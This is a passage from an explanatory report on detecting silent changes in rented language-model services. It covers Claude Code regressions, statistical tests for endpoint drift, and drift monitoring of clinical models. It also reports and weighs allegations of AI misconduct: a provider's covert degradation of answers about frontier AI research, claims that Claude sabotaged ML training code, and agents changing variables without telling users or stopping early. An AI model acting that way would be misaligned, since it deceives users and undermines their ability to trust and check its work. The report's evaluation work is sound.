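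The second change, on March 26, was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented the cache from making repeated requests cheap, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits so quickly. Anthropic fixed the bug, which like the first change had affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on April 10.

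On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Opus 4.7, released that day, tended to be wordy. The line affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 until Anthropic removed it on April 20.

These dates produce a confusing pattern:

| Dates in 2026 | What was different | Sessions affected |
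|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower default effort | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the default setting |
| March 26 – April 7 | Lower default effort and repeated deletion of reasoning | The same, plus any session with those models resumed after an hour |
| April 7–10 | Repeated deletion of reasoning | Sessions with those models resumed after an hour |
| April 10–16 | Nothing | None, once users had installed the fix |
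| April 16–20 | Word limits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

A user who had set effort to high and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until April 16. Another might have had trouble in March, a good week in April and then trouble again. Together, their complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

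The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, which short tests rarely create. Two unrelated experiments also hid it, one of them a display change that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had Opus 4.7 review the faulty code with access to all the relevant repositories, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

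The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic did not remove lines from the system prompt one at a time and run a broader set of evaluations until the investigation. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points, say from 80% to 77%, a simple comparison needs roughly 2,900 runs with each prompt to detect it reliably. The figure also comes from only one of several evaluations, so the loss on other work may have been smaller or larger.

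Some people doubted that this account was complete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had pruned idle sessions to cut costs and that "latency" was an excuse. Others pointed out that Claude Code sends some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. Anthropic's account doesn't mention this, though it is another reason the model doing the work may not be the one the user chose.

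### An audit of 6,852 session files

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic came from one heavy user. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, and Claude wrote the text. Until February 12 the agent read 6.6 files for every one it edited, and after March 8 it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. These log counts are good evidence that the agent was working differently.

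The session files are much weaker evidence about the cause. The ratio of reads to edits fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16 and 1.6 at the end of March. InfoQ finds that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but about three quarters of the fall came before Anthropic's first change on March 4, and the files end on April 1, two weeks before Anthropic added the word limits. Something else must have contributed, possibly the release of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February or a change in the user's projects.

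In March the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more, spread over ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the number of prompts the user typed barely changed. An agent that works alone for half an hour has more chances to go wrong than one that a person is watching. Most of the January logs can't be checked because Claude had deleted them.

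The audit attributes the decline to shallower reasoning and notes that users reported it just as Anthropic was removing the reasoning text from session files. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the change only hid the text and did not affect the reasoning. Once the text was hidden, the audit had to estimate its length from the length of an accompanying signature. The two lengths had correlated at 0.971 while both were visible, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether they still did.

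The audit's count of the agent making excuses or stopping early is weak evidence that these behaviours became more common. The script that caught them fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the user wrote it in response to those behaviours, so its log could hardly show how common they had been earlier.

### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that passed many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. The 319-page system card made an exception for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well and without telling the user.

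According to the original wording, preserved in Willison (2026), Anthropic could alter the prompt, push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of additional trained weights. With the last method, different requests to the same model name would run on different weights. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

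Anthropic was worried about speeding up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards, a reason it repeats in the revised *System Card* (2026). Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that enforcing this ban with filters would stop the customers most willing to break it.

Researchers reacted angrily. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research, which would increase the imbalance of power. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared academics could no longer benchmark the model properly.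 If a provider may secretly weaken some answers, a tester can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the safeguard.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to keep others from building frontier models with Fable but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. That seems the better view, because a visible refusal can enforce the same rule without corrupting anyone's results.

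Anthropic backed down within two days. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Since then, Anthropic's apps have sent flagged requests to an Opus model and notified the user. The API blocks flagged requests and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

Visible safeguards also change under a fixed name. Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release and triggered a downgrade, but soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic suspended the model on June 12 because of US export controls. It returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity filter that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A coding agent could therefore finish a task on June 11 and be blocked on the same task on July 2. Because each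 block comes with a reason, the agent's owner can count the blocks and see the change, which would have been impossible with the hidden safeguards.

### The complaints of November 2026

On November 24, Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, wrote that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Arbus denied that the company degrades answers about AI research as it serves them to users. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), Arbus later added that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work either, and acknowledged that the hidden safeguards of June were a mistake.

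Anthropic deliberately limited some skills in its newest model, Fable 5.2, during training. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch post, in which the company wrote that it had held the model to about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving language model architectures. Anthropic announced the limits and released the model under a new name, so this isn't a change behind an existing name.

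机器之心's *Claude被指蓄意破坏AI研究* (2026) recounts the most specific accusation, which came from Astropulse, a developer of pixel-art tools. An image model built with Claude's help looked worse after 24,000 training steps than one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. The developer found that Claude had frozen part of the model despite an instruction not to, and that its code recomputed data at every step instead of storing it as it was supposed to. These faults would waste a lot of computing time, but they could also be ordinary mistakes, and a single project can't show that Claude makes them more often in machine learning than elsewhere. A fair comparison would also have Claude audit Gemini's code.

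Breunig found only screenshots and anecdotes behind the complaints, with no complete logs or repeatable experiments. He suggests that current models make many decisions without asking, and a user who dislikes those decisions may see sabotage. In his own experiments, Claude changed several variables between runs without telling him. GPT and GLM models caused similar trouble, and instructions to change one thing at a time mostly fixed the problem. Claude's admissions of error, which Schirano and others cited, are weak evidence, since models tend to apologize to an angry user even when they were right.

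This evidence doesn't prove sabotage, and Breunig's explanation is more likely. But after June the suspicion isn't foolish, and customers can't check Arbus's denial. Matched tasks would be a better test. A researcher could plant the same bug in two similar programs, one that trains a language model and one that simulates the weather, and have Claude and a rival model repair both many times. The repairs shouldn't require the skills Anthropic says it limited. If only Claude did worse on the training program, that would support the complaint, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was how Anthropic trained the model or how it served it.

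## Tests for whether the served model has changed

The refund shop can't look inside its provider's servers, but it can send the same prompts in March and in June and compare the answers. Let x be a prompt and y an answer, and let P and Q give the probability of each answer in March and in June. The shop wants to know whether

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in its set

A test for whether the served model has changed can use only samples of answers from the two distributions being compared, P and Q. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the question about rented language models this way.

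### Why identical requests get different answers

A simple test is to set the temperature to 0, so the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and check whether the answers match word for word. They often differ even when the model hasn't changed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. A word-for-word comparison of two of these answers picked at random would wrongly report a change more than nine times in ten.

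All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in a batch and uses whichever order of additions is fastest for the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. The shop's answer can therefore vary with other customers' traffic.

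Thinking Machines found that the calculations that produce a model's text give the same result every time if the batch is the same. Many engineers had attributed differences between answers to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. When researchers at Thinking Machines used the same order of additions for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this method took 42 seconds instead of 26, which gives providers a reason not to use it.

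### Tests that use token probabilities

Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens with the text. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 60% becomes −0.51. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built a test on these numbers in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They repeatedly send the single letter "x" as the prompt and ask for one token of output. The log probabilities vary slightly between requests because of batching and differences in hardware, so the test compares averages.

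For each token i that appears in the returned lists, let aᵢ be its average log probability in the first period and bᵢ its average in the second. With n tokens, the statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If a token is missing from one list, the researchers give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher. Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests in each month:

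| Token | March | Average | June | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51, −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.61, −0.61 | −0.61 | 0.10 |
| "X" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. To judge whether that is large, the shop runs a permutation test. It pools the eight requests, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recomputes S each time. Of the 70 divisions, only the real one and the same one with the groups swapped give an S as high as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With more requests there are too many divisions to list, so the researchers use a random selection.

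In this example, the probability of "The" fell from 60% to 54% and that of "X" rose from 30% to 37%. A shop that could only count the words it received would need about 800 answers from each month to detect this change reliably, compared with four if it had log probabilities.

To compare their test with others, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training the models further, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. Here, the c-statistic is the chance that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. The costs are for sampling every prompt once an hour for a year at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1.

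| Test | c-statistic (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | $332 |
| Model equality testing on 50-token answers | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. They were also better at detecting very small changes, reliably revealing the deletion of a thousandth of a model's weights. About a sixteenth had to be deleted before the algebra questions reliably detected the change, and half for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

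The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for up to several months each. They compared each day's hourly readings with the previous day's and flagged a jump only if it was both large in absolute terms and unusually large for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, 34 of them on open-weight models.

Endpoints serving open-weight models had most of the changes, and this doesn't seem to be only because there were more of them. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models, the closed-model endpoints had three changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, while the open-model endpoints had 34 in about 31. OpenAI's own endpoints had none. Anyone can download an open model and serve it in their own way, so a familiar model name may be a weaker sign of stability when the model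 is open.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. Of the providers the researchers asked, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one change, at the provider Chutes, looks superficial. The names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests an edit to the software that converts tokens into text.

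### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Only 23% of the endpoints that the same researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use "border inputs", which are prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

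If the scores of two leading tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

In a perfect tie, d is 0 and each token comes up half the time. Suppose a small change to the model moves d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises to 50.2%, which the shop wouldn't notice. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 73%. At 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so a prompt that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one.

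Low temperature makes small changes harder to detect on an ordinary prompt, where one token is the clear favorite. If that token's logit leads by 2, it wins practically every time at a temperature of 0.01, and it still does after the lead shrinks to 1.99. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches 0, a small change becomes undetectable on prompts with a single most likely token, while almost any kind of small change becomes ever easier to detect on prompts where tokens tie for most likely.

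Exact ties between tokens should almost never happen, but rounding creates them, and variation between batches then determines which token is chosen. This randomness makes word-for-word checks unreliable, but it also makes border inputs easy to find. The researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep any that produce more than one answer. They searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. Including endpoints that always reason before answering raised this to 78%. Two endpoints hid the reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token.

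On a set of altered models like the earlier one, border inputs reached a c-statistic of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Before searching the 131 endpoints, the researchers had set up daily checks on 53 endpoints from a separate set. These checks ran for 23 days and used up to five border inputs per endpoint, with three answers to each. Eight of the endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days. One change is well corroborated, because Together AI's public changelog records that the company had redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Two others may be connected with another entry in that changelog, and the remaining five are unexplained. The 131 endpoints each cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it is less certain how often border inputs exist on the expensive models that many agents use.

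Border inputs are specific to one model and may stop being ties when it changes, so the shop has to search for new ones after each alarm. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by using one fixed set of prompts for all models. Their Stability Monitor turns each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how far the new answers are from the old ones. When they changed the model, the serving software or the numerical precision, the next check detected the change. Detecting a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks. Each check needs 800 short requests, far more than a check with border inputs.

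*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of longer texts, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. These features distinguished several older OpenAI models from one another, but the method needs a lot of generated text.

### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

All of these tests can compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. A customer who has just signed up with a provider has no earlier outputs, so they need another reference, such as the published weights of an open model, to check whether they are getting the model they are paying for.

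Gao and colleagues compare whole answers. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, and call this count k. The difference between the endpoint and the reference is then

(average k between two reference answers) + (average k between two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average k between one of each)

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected lower precision or a hidden watermark in a median of 77.4% of cases in simulations that compared answers token by token. It did much worse in the later comparison, with a c-statistic of 0.67, mainly because many of the alterations there were far smaller.

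For "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?", Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights. Some differences were large, and Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, which passed every test.

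A provider could hide a change of model by detecting repeated test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make this harder by sending 100 ordinary user messages once each. For each message, they generate 100 answers on their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how improbable its words are according to their copy, then rank the provider's answer among the others. The ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the models are the same, and tend to bunch up if they differ.

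The rank-based test did better than Gao and colleagues' test in most of the reported comparisons, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models tried. The rank-based test also works only for models whose weights are public.

Closed models need a different reference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for resellers, which pass customers' requests on to a model they claim to have access to. The researchers ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, even when asked to choose at random. The researchers put five such questions to the maker's official service 1,000 times each and stored the results. To check a reseller, they ask each question 50 times and compare the proportions. With 16 models, including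 Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test distinguished the claimed model from almost every substitute. In the four cases for which they calculated costs, a check cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

These tests can also estimate how much traffic a reseller diverts to a substitute model. In simulations where half the requests were diverted, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points. The estimate assumes that the reseller diverts requests at random, which it wouldn't do if it recognized the test questions.

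| Test | What it needs | Usual comparison | Requests to the endpoint per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Its own past | 10–24 |
| Border inputs | Text, temperature near 0 | Its own past | 15 |
| Stability Monitor | Text | Its own past | 800 |
| Model equality testing | Text | Published weights or its own past | 250 |
| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the model | Published weights | 100 |
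| Reseller test | Text | The maker's official service | 250 |

*KBF* (2026), another test for resellers, rejects comparisons with an endpoint's own past because resellers change their servers and settings so often. The refund shop, however, rents directly from the model's maker and wants to find changes in the official service, so it needs to use the answers it saved in March as its reference. If it collected new reference answers in June and tested the same service that month, both sets of answers would include the change.

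### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means that the distribution of answers has probably changed, but the agent may still be working as well as before. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Two endpoints can be right equally often but phrase their answers differently, or both be nearly always wrong but make quite different mistakes.

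A test can also flag a model for a trivial reason. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, model equality testing flagged one company's version of a Mistral model every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and when the researchers restored it, the test flagged the model 21% of the time. A missing space could still break software that expects one, just as the formatting marks around GPT-4's code broke software in 2023.

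These tests also can't identify which part changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another company's hardware after a machine failed. New weights could have set off the same alarm. Some endpoints are so unstable that an alarm means very little. In November 2025, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model served by DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the version served by Moonshot, the model's maker, raised none.

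The shop can cause a false alarm by changing its own settings. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but altered the system prompt, the temperature or other settings. With GPT-6 Sol, the test rejected the genuine model every time after all the larger alterations, such as giving the model a persona. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the checks after moderate alterations, such as a request for answers in the data format JSON. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the checks after minor alterations. The shop should therefore save the full request with each answer and send the same request every time.

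After an alarm, the shop can run the agent on tasks with known answers, using recorded tool results, and compare the success rate with the rate from March. If the rate is the same, the change may not matter. Some alarms will be false, especially if the shop tests every hour.

### What a clean result can miss

A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to detect. Suppose a border input gives the answers A and B equally often, and then 16% of the traffic starts going to faulty servers that always answer A. That was the worst hourly share in Anthropic's routing fault of 2025. A's share rises only from 50% to 58%, and the shop would need about 600 answers from each period to detect that reliably. Log probabilities help somewhat, because about four of a day's 24 hourly readings would look odd if examined individually. But the daily average would move only about a sixth as far as it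 would if every request were affected. If routing is sticky, as it was then, a test may keep reaching healthy servers and miss the fault.

According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), much of the research in this area is about providers that swap one model for another. Pooling many answers helps detect a swap because it averages out the variation within each model. But a rise in that variation may be the fault the shop is looking for, so it should check the spread of its results as well as the average.

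Short prompts also leave most of an agent's work untested. The prompt "x" is one or two tokens long, while an agent may read tens of thousands before it acts. Chauvin and colleagues found that prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only slightly better than "x", but their models were altered throughout the weights, which affects any prompt. A fault in servers set up for long contexts might not affect "x". Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a provider could make answers shorter without altering the first token.

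The shop can close part of this gap by saving a few long contexts from its March runs and asking the model for the next token after each. At the GPT-4.1 price those researchers used, one request a day with a 50,000-token context would cost about $55 a year, and one an hour would cost about $1,300.

A test can also miss a change because of the prompts or settings it uses. The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 applied only to requests about developing frontier language models, so no test with other prompts could have found them. The reseller test turns reasoning off where it can, so it is a poor way to detect that a provider has lowered the default reasoning effort.

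A test of the API also doesn't cover the provider's finished products. Even a perfect test would have missed the three changes to the software around Claude Code's models in spring 2026. A team that uses a finished agent has to send its test prompts through that product. If the product doesn't offer log probabilities or temperature control, the team can still compare whole answers.

A test that compares each day only with the day before, like the one in the study of 189 endpoints, can miss slow change. The shop can solve this by keeping its March answers as a permanent reference, but it has to collect them in March. If it didn't, it can still compare the endpoint with the model's weights if those are public. If the model is closed, the shop cannot recover the missing answers once the provider has changed the service.

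## Monitoring a deployed system over time

A test of the provider's endpoint can show that a model has changed, but the refund shop mainly needs to know whether its customers are getting worse service. To find out, it has to keep grading the agent's work after launch and decide when a bad week is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Sample sizes and repeated checks

The simplest check compares the success rates of two periods. The number of runs it needs in each period is roughly

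n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change. With this many runs, the shop has an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the 5% significance level).

| Fall in success rate | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 |
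| 80% to 77% | 2,900 |

These figures are for a single comparison on a date chosen in advance. Suppose the shop instead runs a new test every day for 30 days, each at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing several measurements each day raises that chance further.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* examines false alarms from five common drift detectors under continuous monitoring. One of them, the population stability index, compares how values are spread across a set of ranges. It gave frequent false alarms on small batches and became much steadier above about 200 samples. Making every test stricter to allow for the number of tests reduced false alarms, but often made them miss real changes.

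The shop therefore needs an alarm rule that accounts for repeated checks, and it can judge the rule by its false alarm rate and its detection delay. The false alarm rate is how often the rule raises an alarm when nothing has changed, expressed as either a probability over a fixed period or the average number of runs between false alarms. The detection delay is the number of runs between a real change and the alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

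### A running total of evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence from one run to the next. The shop first chooses a good success rate, say 90%, and a bad one it wants to catch, say 80%. Each result then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the bad rate than at the good one:

failure: ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.69
success: ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12

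The shop adds each score to the total, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches 4. For example:

| Result | Success | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.96 |

If the running total could go negative, it would fall far below zero during a good spring, and a decline in June would go unnoticed until it had cancelled that out.

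While the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the scores average 0.1 × 0.69 − 0.9 × 0.12, or about −0.04 per run, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the success rate falls to 80%, they average about +0.044, and at that pace the total would take roughly 90 runs to reach the threshold of 4. The true average delay is nearer 75 runs, because early successes can't pull the total below zero. False alarms come about once every 1,800 runs. A team that grades 20 runs a day would catch the fall in four or five days and have a false alarm about every three months. Raising the threshold to 5 would add about 23 runs to the delay and nearly triple the average time between false alarms.

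The rule takes longer to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If success falls only to 85%, the total rises very slowly, and the rule takes around 200 runs to raise an alarm.

CUSUM also assumes the 90% is exact. If the shop estimated it from 100 runs at launch, the true rate could easily be 87%, and false alarms would then be about four times as frequent. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a CUSUM that keeps re-estimating the starting performance and adjusts its threshold for the uncertainty. In their simulations, the chance of a false alarm still exceeded the 10% target when the initial data set was small.

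### Control charts and adaptive windows

A basic control chart is easier to explain to a manager. The shop plots each day's success rate and raises an alarm if it falls more than three standard errors below the usual rate. With 50 graded runs a day and a usual rate of 90%, the limit is about 77%. If the underlying rate falls to 80%, each day's result has a 29% chance of being below the limit, so an alarm takes three or four days on average, or about 170 runs. False alarms occur less than once in 300 days.

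A CUSUM with its threshold raised to about 6 has a false alarm rate similar to the chart's and needs about 125 runs to raise an alarm. It is faster than the chart because the chart tests each day separately, so a whole week at 80% does not trigger an alarm unless one day crosses the chart's limit. The chart still works well for detecting a sudden collapse.

Control charts can also track a system's inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulates 60 days of monitoring at 100 images a day and detects changes such as children's chest X-rays arriving at a system that expects adults'.

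An adaptive window doesn't require the shop to choose a bad rate in advance. The best-known version, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance should allow, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In its original form, the allowed difference is

ε = √[ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2 ]

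where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ at 0.05, a ten-point fall exceeds ε only when each part has about 1,200 runs. Practical versions take the observed variation into account and need fewer, but a rule that looks for any change at any time will generally be slower than a CUSUM aimed at the right one. For large or obvious changes the delay can be short. In an example in the documentation of CapyMOA, a software library for streams of data, ADWIN detects a change after 24 observations.

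The adaptive window also helps the shop estimate when the change happened, because the data left after the cut is mostly from after the change. The shop can then look for a cause around that time.

### Calibration monitoring in hospitals

*Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020) applies an adaptive window to hospital risk models. The method keeps a calibration curve, which gives the actual risk for each predicted risk, and adjusts it after every patient instead of waiting for a yearly review.

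Suppose the curve shows that patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 8%. If the next such patient dies, the curve moves up in proportion to 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. If the patient survives, it moves down in proportion to 0.08. ADWIN then monitors the gap between the model's predictions and the curve, and raises an alarm only if the gap grows. In simulations, the windows ADWIN returned contained mostly patients from after the change, so a hospital could use them to correct the model.

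In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) ran this method on ten years of records from US veterans' hospitals, covering about 1.57 million operations. Three models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The alarms led to two recalibrations of the death model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model. A fixed yearly schedule would have recalibrated each model ten times.

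The method monitored all patients together, and recalibrating for the whole population sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the differences in accuracy between men and women or between Black and white patients. Similarly, a refund agent could get worse for customers who write in Spanish without changing the overall rate much. The shop can track such groups separately, but each additional series adds false alarms.

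Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used a simpler rule to decide when to update models that predicted whether a patient hospitalized with COVID-19 would be alive after 28 days. They calculated the average gap between predicted and observed survival over 2,000 patients, moved this window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever the gap exceeded 0.03.

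Survival rose from 77% in the early data to 89% among the 25,677 later patients. For the main model, the results were:

| | Calibration gap | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, early patients at one hospital | 0.047 | 0.772 |
| Original model, later patients | 0.119 | 0.758 |
| Updated model, later patients | 0.016 | 0.755 |

A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have seen almost no change. A simple correction, shifting all the predictions by the same amount, reduced the gap to 0.021, nearly as good as the full update.

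The original model's gap was above 0.03 even on the early patients, though, so some of the improvement probably came from fixing a model that had never met the standard. Successive windows also share 1,500 of their 2,000 patients, so one bad stretch can affect four checks in a row, which makes four consecutive alarms much weaker evidence than they seem.

### Alarms based on inputs alone

Monitoring a system's inputs avoids the time needed for grading, but a change in inputs does not necessarily mean that performance has changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested a drift detector on 239,235 chest X-rays from three hospital sites in Ontario. The detector compared images and model outputs from two periods without using any diagnoses. It detected the shift that came with COVID-19, after some delay,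 while the model's average c-statistic stayed almost level. The model was designed to detect 14 other conditions, and it may simply have remained good at detecting them.

Detecting a change in inputs can take a lot of data too. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of men, they could detect the change in samples of 4,000 images once the increase reached 40%, but never in samples of 500, even at 50%. Sensitivity also varied between groups, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. With the larger samples, they could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%.

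A detector can also miss a real change in the inputs. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, monitored a model's predictions of death at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector found no shift at two hospitals that had switched to a more sensitive troponin test. It monitored the model's outputs, which may have depended very little on the new test. It did find shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, and those shifts came with less accurate ranking of patients by risk in some groups.

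Subasri and colleagues then used alarms to trigger updates, with a 14-day window and 1,000 hospital stays per test. They report that during the pandemic this raised the c-statistic by 0.44 over a frozen model, which is hard to believe. The maximum is 1, so the frozen model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, although models of this kind in the same study mostly scored around 0.8. The updates may well have helped, but the size of the improvement needs checking.

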